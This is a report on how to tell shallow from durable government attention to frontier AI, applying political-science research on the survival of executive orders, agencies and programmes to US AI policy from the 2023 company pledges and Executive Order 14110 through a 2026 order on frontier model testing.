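# Indicators for distinguishing shallow from durable government attention to frontier AI

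## What shallow and durable attention mean, and how each can be measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 several governments began to treat these models as a safety problem, and people have since disagreed about how deep that interest went. Policy depth is how hard it would be, in votes, money and time, to undo what a government has done on an issue. An indicator is an observable fact, such as a budget line or a staff count, that an outsider can use to judge that depth. The practical question is which indicators an observer at the end of 2023 could have used to tell whether governments' interest in frontier AI would last.

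OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within five days it had over a million users. Six months later the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war. TIME's review of AI policy in 2023 picked out three milestones: President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England two days later, and the provisional deal of 8 December on the European Union's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7% of a company's global revenue. Britain also turned a task force into an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was holding "AI Insight Forums" to build support for legislation, and the United Nations had an AI advisory body.

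Some of these events were easier to reverse than others. Experts told TIME they thought Biden's executive order went as far as a president's powers allow, and that anything more forceful would need a law from Congress.

### Attention and commitment

Attention is what officials talk about and spend meeting time on, including in speeches, hearings and summits. Commitment consists of law, money and staff, and is harder to end. A committee chair can end a series of hearings without a vote by scheduling hearings on something else, while closing an agency usually means dismissing people, reassigning money and sometimes repealing a law. Attention still matters because legislatures rarely act on a subject they have never discussed, but a great deal of it can pass without producing any commitment. Attention is shallow if it leaves no commitments, and durable if it leaves commitments that still work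 after the public has lost interest.

*Up and Down with Ecology*, by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), gives the best-known account of how attention rises and fades. It uses Americans' sudden interest in the environment to describe a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts but not the public. In the second, dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that government can solve the problem soon. In the third, they gradually realise the cost of solving it, including sacrifices by those who benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored and a newer issue draws them away. In the fifth, the old issue remains in limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

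Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and to be unexciting in themselves. Frontier AI fits this description only in part. Powerful companies profit from it, but the gravest harms that worried governments in 2023 lay in the future and would not be limited to a minority, and each new model makes news. The cycle is a reasonable first guess for frontier AI, but not a reliable forecast.

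For measuring attention, the most useful part of Downs's argument is his claim that institutions, programmes and policies created during a peak of interest "almost always persist" and often have some effect after attention has shifted. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the agency that ran much of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty from 1964. If Downs was right, an observer in 2023 should have given less weight to the volume of talk and counted the new institutions.

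*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of this by coding 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas where the data allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. This supports Downs on attention, which fell after the peak but not to its old level. It is weaker support for the claim that institutions persist, because replacing and closing agencies also counts as activity. In commerce, for instance, replacements made up 38 percent of events in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76 percent in the 1940s.

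The OEO, Downs's own example, was gone nine years after his article appeared. *A Mission Without Precedent* (LaRochelle 2023) describes how Richard Nixon tried and failed to abolish it in 1973, how it became the Community Services Administration in 1974, and how Ronald Reagan's administration shut that agency down on 30 September 1981.

### Legal and budget terms

In the United States, an executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to federal agencies. In *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, Richards (2021) explains that an order has legal force only if it draws on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. An order remains in force after the president leaves office, but the next president can revoke it at once, without consulting anyone. Richards gives the example of a rule about telling contractors' employees that they need not join a union.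 George H. W. Bush ordered it in April 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Other countries have rough equivalents, such as a decree, or a minister's decision to set up a unit inside a department.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and normally only the legislature can repeal it. In the United States, repeal takes majorities in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, a government with a secure majority can usually get a repeal through, so a statute gives less protection there. Codification means putting into statute something that exists only by executive decision. Congress codified a set of executive orders imposing sanctions on Russia, so a president who wants to end those sanctions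 now has to follow the procedure in the statute.

The US Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation permits spending on a purpose, often for several years, and a separate appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. The president's budget is neither, and this decided the court case over the attempt to close the OEO. In 1972 Congress authorised the OEO's local programmes until June 1975, and it had appropriated money up to June 1973. In his January 1973 budget message, Nixon requested nothing for the following year, and the acting director, Howard Phillips, told the roughly 930 local antipoverty agencies to start winding up. Staff unions and several of the agencies sued, and the federal judge found for them in *Local 2677, American Fed. of Gov. Emp. v. Phillips* (Jones 1973). Jones held that a budget is "nothing more than a proposal to the Congress" and that Phillips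 had to keep the programme running until the money ran out or Congress ended it.

The ruling left Congress free to end the programme by not funding it. A statute can stop an executive from acting alone, but it offers little protection against a legislature that withholds money. Congress can also withhold money from work based on an executive order. In a series of appropriations laws from 1997 to 2009, it barred spending on a legal unit based on an order Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1943.

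### Five indicators

The five indicators below form a scale devised for this report. Most of its parts come from political science, but the selection and ranking are not an established standard, and someone else could reasonably weigh the indicators differently.

**Legal basis** is the kind of instrument a policy rests on. The ladder below runs from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Rung | Who must agree to undo it | What happens if nobody acts |
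|---|---|---|
| Speech | Nobody; the speaker moves on | It fades |
| Pledge by companies or governments | Each signatory, for itself | It stays on paper, and nobody can enforce it |
| Executive order or ministerial decision | The president or minister then in office | It stays in force |
| Funded programme | The legislature, usually at the next budget | It ends when the money runs out |
| Statute with penalties | The legislature and, in the US, the president, unless Congress overrides a veto | It stays in force |

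The ranking is imperfect in the middle. A funded programme ranks above an executive order because, on Jones's reasoning, an executive cannot simply cancel what Congress has authorised and paid for. But an executive order stays in force by default, without the new vote that a programme needs to continue.

Parts of a single instrument can also fare differently. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI rules affect the public, records each instrument's date and whether it is in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory, proposed or absent. It reports that a December 2020 requirement for US federal agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses was still in place after April 2025, two changes of president later. A 2024 memorandum had added duties to notify the people affected and let them opt out, but its April 2025 replacement dropped both. None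 of these rules concerned frontier models, but an assessment of the legal basis for frontier AI policy also has to examine each provision separately, and record both when the legislature voted for a penalty and when the penalty starts to apply.

**Money** covers whether a body has its own budget line, how many years of funding the government has committed to, and how much the budget has changed after inflation. The relevant figure is the amount the legislature approved, which can be much smaller than the request. In 1966 the OEO's director first requested $3.5 billion, the White House asked Congress for $1.75 billion, and Congress appropriated $1.6 billion. The date of measurement also matters. Jones noted that Congress had never funded the OEO before the fiscal year began, so an empty budget line may only mean that the bill is late.

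Peters and Hogwood distrusted budget changes as a sign of political interest, partly because spending changes with the number of people entitled to benefits. They preferred to count organisations founded, replaced and closed. Their objection hardly applies to a small technical body that pays no benefits, so its budget seems worth tracking.

**People** covers how many technical posts the body has filled, whether its head is permanent or acting, and turnover, the share of staff who leave in a year. Only filled posts count, because new posts are easy to announce. Staffing can also change before other indicators do. By the time of the 1973 ruling, employees were already leaving the local antipoverty agencies and outside businesses had become unwilling to deal with them, although Congress had changed no law. High turnover is not always a sign of fading attention, because technical staff also leave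 government for better pay.

**Survival across a change of government** can be in name, meaning the body or policy still exists, or in function, meaning it still does what its founders set it up to do. Peters and Hogwood distinguish maintenance, where an organisation keeps the same task, from succession, where a new organisation takes over a similar problem, and termination, where nothing replaces it. They also warn that an organisation's name and task can change independently. Governments reorganise offices without changing their work, while the US Army Corps of Engineers changed its approach to the environment but hardly changed its structure. The US Office of Economic Opportunity lost its name in 1974 and its successor agency closed in 1981, but other federal departments carried on most of its programmes.

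Comparing a body's founding list of tasks with what it does now shows whether it still performs its function. Formal continuity is a poor substitute for this comparison. Gaikwad and colleagues report that in 2023 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho searched public records for evidence that US agencies had carried out 45 federal AI requirements, and could verify fewer than 40 percent of them. A change of governing party is also a harder test of durability than a change of leader within the same party.

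**Legislative activity** covers hearings, the witnesses who appear at them, bills, and the conversion rate, which is the share of introduced bills that become law. Apart from the resulting laws, this indicator measures attention, and it is included for comparison with the others. Raw counts mix subjects. US states had one AI law in 2016 and 131 in 2024, but that total includes AI laws of every kind. Raw counts also don't show whether a proposal supports or opposes a policy. LaRochelle recounts that in the Congress of 1965 to 1967, Republicans proposed more than 25 amendments to cut the War on Poverty's funding, move its programmes elsewhere or abolish the OEO, and a simple tally would count all of these as interest in poverty. The conversion rate can fall while the number of new laws rises, because a surge of attention brings more bills, many of them with no prospect of passing. It also misses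 text that passes inside a larger bill.

### Keeping the evidence apart from the outcome

Survival cannot be used in quite the same way as the other four indicators, because if "durable" means "has lasted", citing a policy's survival as evidence that it is durable only repeats the definition. Downs came close to this in 1972, when his article cited the OEO's existence eight years after its founding as evidence that such bodies persist. Within a year the president was trying to abolish it. The other indicators would have given a more mixed picture, since the OEO had a statute and an authorisation but also a long record of attempts in Congress to cut or abolish it.

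The solution is to measure legal basis, money, people and legislative activity at an early date, and to check survival later. The case histories therefore use the same three dates: the end of 2023, just after the surge; February 2025, by which time Labour had replaced the Conservatives in Britain and Donald Trump had returned to the White House; and December 2026. Each measurement may use only information available on that date. Survival to February 2025 is therefore an outcome for predictions made at the end of 2023, and can also serve as evidence for predictions about December 2026.

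Even with careful dating, three years is a short time in which to judge durability. A policy still in place in December 2026 could end later, as the OEO and its successor did after 17 years. Governments also tend to pass laws on subjects they already care about, so a strong legal basis may be a sign of deep interest more than a cause of survival. And anyone choosing indicators in 2026 already knows how several of the cases turned out, so they can easily favour the measures that happened to work without meaning to.

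## What past research shows about which policies last

Downs had one main example for his claim that new institutions almost always persist. Political scientists have since tracked how long thousands of executive orders, agencies, laws and programmes lasted, mostly in the United States, and the claim now looks too strong. More than half of the federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of that period. Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the executive orders issued since 1937, even though a president can revoke an order alone, while closing an agency often takes an act of Congress. Part of the explanation is that an order can stay formally in force long after anyone has stopped acting on it.

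### Hazard and survival

Most of this research uses survival analysis, which works with two quantities. The hazard is the risk that a policy ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The survival function gives the share of policies still in force after any number of years. To get from the first to the second, multiply the chances of getting through each year. If the yearly hazards are h₁, h₂ and so on, the share left after t years is

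S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ).

Suppose there are two groups of executive orders, with invented numbers for their risk of revocation. Orders in the first group have a 5 percent risk every year. Orders in the second have a 2 percent risk in most years, but a 24 percent risk in the first year after the presidency passes to the other party, which in this example happens at the start of year five.

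| Orders still in force after | Steady risk | Risk that jumps in year five |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 81% | 92% |
| 5 years | 77% | 70% |
| 8 years | 66% | 66% |

Over eight years, the two groups survive equally well, but the second looks much safer at the end of year four and the first looks much safer a year later. Surviving four years under a friendly president is therefore poor evidence that a policy will last. If the presidency changes party after one year instead of four, only 74 percent of the second group is left at the end of year two, compared with 90 percent of the first.

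Many policies are still in force when researchers stop collecting data. Leaving them out would make policies look shorter-lived than they are, so survival methods count each one as having lasted at least until that point. The most common method, the Cox model, estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard, which is the risk that a policy still in force ends at a given time. A factor that doubles the hazard raises a 3 percent yearly risk to about 6 percent.

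### Executive orders

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Sharece Thrower (2017) applied survival analysis to US executive orders from 1937 to 2013. The results supported Thrower's theory that an order's lifespan depends partly on the conditions when it was signed and partly on later politics. According to the theory, a president whose party does not control Congress (divided government) has to allow for Congress's reaction and tends to sign more moderate orders, which a successor has less reason to revoke. The theory also holds that the risk of revocation rises when a president who disagrees with the signer takes office.

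In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders and about 1,600 revocations. They explain in a supplement that the earlier data attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president and missed 20 others. With these errors fixed, Thrower's original model gave broadly similar results. But the results were fragile, and the estimated effect of divided government could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero depending on which control variables the model included. The estimated effect of disagreement between the signing president and the current one was the most robust.

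Because of this, Lowande and Poznansky chose a simpler test: whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. The average chance was 11 percent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signer's party had controlled Congress. These differences are large relative to 11 percent, but new presidents still left most of the other party's orders in place for at least a term. The average includes many routine orders, so it is a poor guide to an order that an incoming president has campaigned against.

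The article's own finding is that presidents less often revoke orders whose results are hard to reverse. These orders release, move or alter government property, or assign land or staff to a particular use. One set aside land in Nevada for target practice, and after years of bombing the land was good for few other uses. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the rest. With political conditions held constant, the difference in the following term was 6.6 percentage points. Orders that set up a task force, ask for recommendations or lay down procedures are easier to reverse. Hard-to-reverse orders were the majority until the early 1950s but have been about one in five since the Reagan years. The measure is rough, since Lowande and Poznansky classified 63 percent of the orders by matching phrases in their titles and assumed that agencies had carried them out.

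A count of revocations can be misleading. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House described them as obsolete or inactive. The mass revocation set a record, made the news and suited the administration's campaign for deregulation, but it reversed almost no policy. When Thrower left it out of the analysis, the main effects weakened. Most revocations are not partisan reversals either. Presidents of the signer's own party made more than half of them, and in 29 percent of cases the president who revoked the order had also signed it.

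An order that has not been revoked may still not be a working policy. No rule requires a president to revoke an order before agencies stop following it, and presidents can also rewrite an order and leave it in place. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, reports that presidents altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders in more than one group. Fewer than 1 percent of the amendments were full rewrites. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or high public disapproval.

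All this work is about pressure from outside the executive branch. Thrower, writing on the blog Notice & Comment, lists how an order takes shape inside government as a subject still to be studied. It would be useful to know, for example, whether agencies protect orders they helped draft.

### Agencies

The best evidence on agencies comes from David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), which uses the federal government's directory, the *United States Government Manual*, to list the agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. Of the 426 agencies it counts, 251 had closed by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, although the article prints 62. An agency that only changed its name or moved whole into a larger department does not count as closed. An earlier, much-cited study by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 closures among 421 agencies, but it sampled the agencies that existed in 1923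 and 1973 and so missed those that opened and closed in between.

Lewis estimated how several conditions changed the hazard:

- A statutory agency was about half as likely to close in a given year as one that rested on executive action.
- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's founding raised the hazard by about 67 percent.
- Control of Congress and the presidency by the same party roughly doubled it.
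- A complete switch, from one party's control of both branches to the other's, raised it by 236 percent, and by over 260 percent in the first year of a new administration.

In a Cox model these effects multiply, so they can be weighed against each other. A statutory agency under an opposing president has an estimated risk about a fifth lower than an executive-created agency under a friendly one. On these figures, a statute roughly offsets the arrival of one hostile president, but not the loss of both branches to opponents.

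Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used nearly the same list to study which design features help an agency last. The median agency had lasted ten years. Being created by statute raised an agency's chance of lasting 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points and of lasting 50 years by 20 to 30 points. Agencies also lasted longer if the law gave their heads fixed terms, required members from both parties, or let the agency's budget bypass White House review. Regulatory agencies were almost twice as likely as others to last 50 years (48 percent against 25).

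Agencies created by statute may last longer because Congress writes statutes for the agencies it cares about most, rather than because the statute itself protects them. The effect remained after Lewis controlled for the agency's type of work and for divided government at its founding, but divided government is a crude measure of how much Congress cared. Lewis's explanation is that a statute makes closure harder and also limits the president's influence, so the agency's decisions stay closer to what Congress wants and Congress has less reason to close it. Rules requiring members from both parties do not make closure legally harder, but agencies with such rules also tended to survive longer, which fits the second part of the explanation.

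These results are discouraging for the money indicator. In Lewis's data, 62 percent of agencies had their own line in the federal budget, and having one made no clear difference to survival. A larger first budget did not help either. Lewis had expected both to matter, reasoning that large agencies are harder to close. Neither measure captures how the budget changed later or how many years of funding the legislature had committed in advance, so the finding counts against the existence of a budget line as an indicator more than against money in general.

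Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close an agency only after they have learned how it performs. The risk of closure should therefore be low at first, rise, and later fall. Using data on agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, they rejected the older view that the risk simply declines with age. A body that has survived its first year or two may be entering the period when it is most likely to be closed.

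Lewis measured how long organisations survived, but their functions often lasted longer, so closures also overstate how much government work disappears. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. It also closed the National Biological Service that year, but most of the staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, lost its staff and most of its functions outright.

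They are also hard to apply to AI because Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the directory. A small unit that tests AI models inside a larger agency would probably have been left out, and if the general argument about size is right, such a unit is easier to close than the agencies Lewis included.

### Laws and programmes

Federal programmes end less often than agencies do. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a programme in its first ten years had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of changing substantially or ending, and a 1 percent chance of ending outright. Over a decade, a third or more of programmes would therefore change substantially or end, but only about one in ten would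 end outright. After roughly ten years the risk fell steadily, partly because interest groups and officials had built up around the programmes. A change of party control in Congress raised the risk, especially for young programmes. When the old majority lost 10 percent of its seats, spending on the programmes it had created fell by around 4 percent.

Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, said in a Niskanen Center interview that people think programmes are immortal because they look at survivors such as Social Security and forget the rest. Every government measure on frontier AI dates from the past few years, so all are still in the period of highest risk.

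Some policies last far longer. *How long do policy changes matter?*, a study of US state referendums, estimates that half the policies are still in place after about 50 years. If the risk were constant, about 1.4 percent of those remaining would end each year. Voters decided these questions directly, which may make legislators reluctant to reopen them, so the estimate shouldn't be applied to ordinary statutes.

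*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined how soon Congress amended significant laws. Laws passed by diverse coalitions were amended sooner than laws passed by strong, unified coalitions, which could entrench what they wanted. This seems to conflict with Thrower's argument that executive orders signed under divided government last longer. One possible explanation is that a president who expects opposition signs a moderate order that successors can tolerate, while a divided Congress passes a compromise that nobody likes much and that later majorities reopen. Unlike repeal, amendment can also strengthen a law, so counting amendments as failures would penalise legislatures for keeping laws up to date.

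Patashnik argues that reforms can unravel because the political contest continues after enactment. Opponents can still fight over rules, exemptions and enforcement, and can defeat much of a law's purpose without repealing it. A reform is safer if it gives people a reason to defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) write that President Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to protect Medicare, the public health insurance programme that began in the 1960s. They did, but Medicare did not lead Congress to extend cover to other groups, as some of its sponsors had hoped it would.

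Testing AI models for dangerous abilities has no constituency comparable to Medicare's beneficiaries. Companies know how much they pay for the testing, but most of the people it protects don't know they have benefited. Firms that sell audits and evaluations could come to defend rules that require testing, but they would be a much smaller group.

A law can also lose its effect because nobody changes it. Galvin and Hacker study "policy drift", in which a policy's results change because lawmakers fail to update its rules as circumstances change. Their cases come from US labour law, health care, welfare and disability policy. The danger seems greater for AI law, since a statute that defines the models it covers by a fixed technical threshold could be out of date within a few years. The difficulty of passing legislation protects a statute from repeal but also makes it hard to revise.

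### Why hearings say less than budgets

Other research compares how easily different parts of government change course. Its central idea, institutional friction, is that the more people who have to agree before an institution acts, the longer pressure builds without result and the bigger the change when it comes. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, ranked government activities by this friction, with hearings near the bottom, executive orders in the middle, and statutes and budgets at the top.

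To test the ranking, they measured yearly percentage changes in each activity since the late 1940s, using 19 policy topics for hearings and laws and the categories of the federal budget for money. They then calculated each series' kurtosis, which is high when most changes are close to zero and a few are enormous. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, compared with about 10 for newspaper stories on political topics and 85 for budget authority, the spending that Congress permits.

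The figures in between fit the theory less well. Statutes scored 24, but House hearings scored 29 and Senate hearings 28, so by this measure hearings moved in bigger jumps than laws. Executive orders scored only about 10. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen warn that kurtosis is too sensitive to extreme values, and they also compare the distributions by other methods. Still, these raw figures don't support the common summary that hearings move smoothly and laws move in jumps. They show a much clearer contrast between budgets and everything else.

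*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found a more orderly pattern in a wider range of data from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In each country, activities with higher decision costs had higher kurtosis. The comparison covers bill introductions as well as hearings, with US series on bills introduced in the House and Senate between 1947 and 1998 (listed in the *Comparative Institutional Friction Web Appendix*).

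The case against relying on hearings and bills is mainly an inference from how easy they are to produce. A single member can introduce a bill, and a committee can hold a hearing out of mild or passing interest. Passing a statute takes much wider agreement, so it is better evidence of strong interest. Bryan Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson make a related argument in a paper in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. They theorise that the more friction there is in a policymaking process, the less fully it reflects public priorities. If so, hearings are a good record of what worries the public but a poor guide to what government will do about it. None of this research directly tested the question that matters most here, which is whether a topic with many hearings in one year is more likely to have a law some years later.

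### How far the findings apply outside the United States

The findings on friction hold up best across countries. Belgium and Denmark are parliamentary systems with coalition governments, and Baumgartner and colleagues found their similarities with the United States stronger than the differences. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* that budget changes follow a common pattern in many Western democracies. Budgets in these democracies normally change little in most years, so one flat year for an AI body is weak evidence about political interest.

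The advantage of a statute should be smaller in a country like Britain, where a majority government can usually repeal it. Lewis notes that politicians in such systems rely more on early benefits and organised beneficiaries to make policies last. Still, Greasley and Hanretty (2016) found that some legal types of British arm's-length bodies lasted longer than others. Regulators that governments had set up to make their promises credible were also less likely to close.

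In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that a change of governing party did not affect an agency's risk of closure, whereas Lewis found that it greatly increased the risk in the United States. Surviving a change of party should therefore count as weaker evidence of durability in Britain, where changes of responsible minister are also worth recording. Greasley and Hanretty also found more closures when the government was heavily indebted, but Carpenter and Lewis found that US agencies were safest when money was tight, apparently because closing an agency has costs.

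None of these studies covers the European Union. Most EU laws need the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which makes repeal difficult. The American findings on statutes therefore probably apply better to the EU than to Britain.

### A prediction for each indicator

Of the predictions below, the one about legal basis has the strongest support and the one about staffing has the weakest. None of the studies measured filled posts or staff turnover, so the staffing prediction rests on reasoning and on cases such as the antipoverty agencies that lost staff in 1973 before any law had changed.

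Testing the prediction about surviving a change of government takes a full year under the new party. February 2025 was only a few weeks into Trump's second term, when Lewis's results would put the risk near its highest, so a US policy's survival to that date is little evidence that it would last. In Britain, Labour had been in office for seven months by then.

| Indicator | Prediction | Support |
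|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Measures that rest on a statute will keep their function more often than those that rest on an order, a ministerial decision or a pledge, especially in the US after January 2025 | Strong for US agencies (Lewis); weaker for Britain |
| Money | A separate budget line will not distinguish bodies that last from those that don't, but funding committed for several years will | First half from Lewis; second half untested |
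| People | If a body loses its function but keeps its name, a fall in filled technical posts or the loss of its permanent head will come before any formal change | No direct study |
| Survival across a change of government | A policy that still works one year after the other party takes office will still work in December 2026 | Moderate for the US (Lewis; UChicago News); weak for Britain |
| Legislative activity | The number of hearings and bills up to the end of 2023 will not show which governments have a binding frontier AI law by December 2026 | Indirect, from research on friction |

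## White House orders and company pledges, 2023 to 2026

Most US federal policy on frontier AI since 2023 has consisted of company pledges and executive orders, both of which are easy to undo. President Biden collected pledges in July 2023 and signed a long executive order that October. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and by September 2026 he was also collecting pledges.

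### The 2023 pledges and Executive Order 14110

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to guard their models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), share information about risks, reward outsiders who found flaws, publish each model's abilities and limits, and develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images. The last two commitments were to study AI's risks to society and to use AI to address social problems. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

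The pledges named no auditor and set no dates or penalties. Both the companies and the White House presented them as a stopgap. The companies said they would keep to them until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and a White House fact sheet from September 2023, copied on the Longterm Wiki, describes them as steps to take while the administration "moves urgently on regulatory action". Eight more companies signed that month and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

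The regulatory action came on 30 October with the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order runs to 36 pages, and most of it concerns matters other than frontier models, such as jobs, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Its strongest frontier provision required the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and how they protected them, who held the weights and how securely, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

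Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Most outside estimates put the largest models of the time a few times below the general threshold. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the general model threshold. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, so several weeks is more realistic.

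A president needs legal authority to impose such a duty, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Wilfully refusing such a demand is a crime. The reporting duty was therefore much firmer than the July pledges, but it did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model, and a bad test result had no automatic consequence.

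The order also started slower work on guidelines for testing models, screening of synthetic DNA orders, identity checks on foreign customers who rent American computing power to train large models, rules for federal agencies' own AI, and a memorandum on AI and national security.

### What happened to each part after January 2025

By the end of 2023, there was good reason to doubt that the order would last. Trump told a rally in Iowa that December that he would cancel it on his first day in office, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. The general survival rate of executive orders would have been misleading, since presidents revoke only about one in ten during the next full term.

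Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, 448 days after it was signed, in an order that cancelled dozens of others. The revocation did not automatically undo what agencies had done under the order. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which required officials to review all of that work and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also set deadlines of 60 days for the budget office to rewrite its guidance and 180 days for an AI action plan.

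The table includes one measure, the AI Diffusion rule, that Biden's officials issued separately from the order.

| Measure | Authority behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | Defense Production Act, at the president's direction | Commerce began using the power by January 2024 and proposed a detailed rule that September. It never finished the rule, and the duty lapsed with the order |
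| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | A law on economic emergencies | Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 and had not finished it when Biden left office |
| Budget office memoranda on federal AI use | Two statutes, as well as the order | The budget office rewrote them in April 2025 |
| National security memorandum | The president's own powers | The White House put it under review and announced no withdrawal in 2025 |
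| DNA synthesis screening | Conditions on federal research money | Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days in May 2025, and the deadline passed without one |
| AI Diffusion export rule | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply |

Commerce's slowness made the reporting rule easier to abandon. Under the September 2024 proposal, companies would have told Commerce every quarter about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they planned for the next six months. The new administration could drop the proposal by no longer working on it, but it would have had to repeal or suspend a finished rule, or at least announce that it would not enforce it.

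The budget office's memoranda lasted better, but they cover the government's own use of AI and contain little about frontier models. The 2024 version required extra safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Its replacement merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept the requirements for testing before use, impact assessments, human oversight and a chief AI officer in each agency. It dropped the duties to notify affected people and to let them opt out.

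Biden signed the national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. It made the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. It also gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop classified tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. Trump's first-day order put all of Biden's national security memoranda under review, with recommendations due in 45 days. It's unclear from the public record how much of the AI memorandum agencies still follow, partly because some of the work is secret.

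The AI Diffusion rule was the most ambitious of these measures and the shortest-lived. Commerce issued it a week before Biden left office. It gave 18 close allies easy access to advanced AI chips, limited the quantity most other countries could import, and nearly banned exports to countries such as China. It also put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, with a formal notice to follow, and told its staff not to enforce it.

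### Did a statute or a formal rule help?

A basis in statute protects a measure less than the ladder of legal bases suggests. Three of the measures in the table had one and still came to nothing. The Defense Production Act allowed a president to demand reports about AI models but did not require it, so Trump could legally stop demanding them. The same was true of the export law, which also exempts its rules from the usual public consultation. That exemption let Biden's officials issue the diffusion rule in their last week and Trump's officials abandon it just as fast.

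The budget office's memoranda, by contrast, were required by statute. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directs the office to issue guidance on federal AI use and update it regularly, and a 2022 law added further duties. A new administration could therefore change the guidance but not abolish it. So it seems more useful to ask whether a statute requires a policy or only permits it than whether the policy has any statutory basis.

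Six measures are too few to prove this, and they differ in other ways. Trump's officials disliked the diffusion rule but had little reason to object to chief AI officers, so those positions might have survived without any statute. The security memorandum fits the pattern poorly, because it had the weakest legal basis of the six and nobody publicly cancelled it in 2025. It mostly gave tasks to security agencies, and the new administration also wanted those agencies to use AI.

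### The orders and the Accord of 2026

Frontier testing remained part of White House policy after the revocation. The priorities of the plan Trump published in July 2025 include evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in the policy database AGORA. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directed against state AI laws.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created new duties for frontier testing on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and a voluntary framework for early government access. The process includes a threshold above which the NSA's director designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the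 framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Commerce Department, which had the central role in 2023, only has to be consulted.

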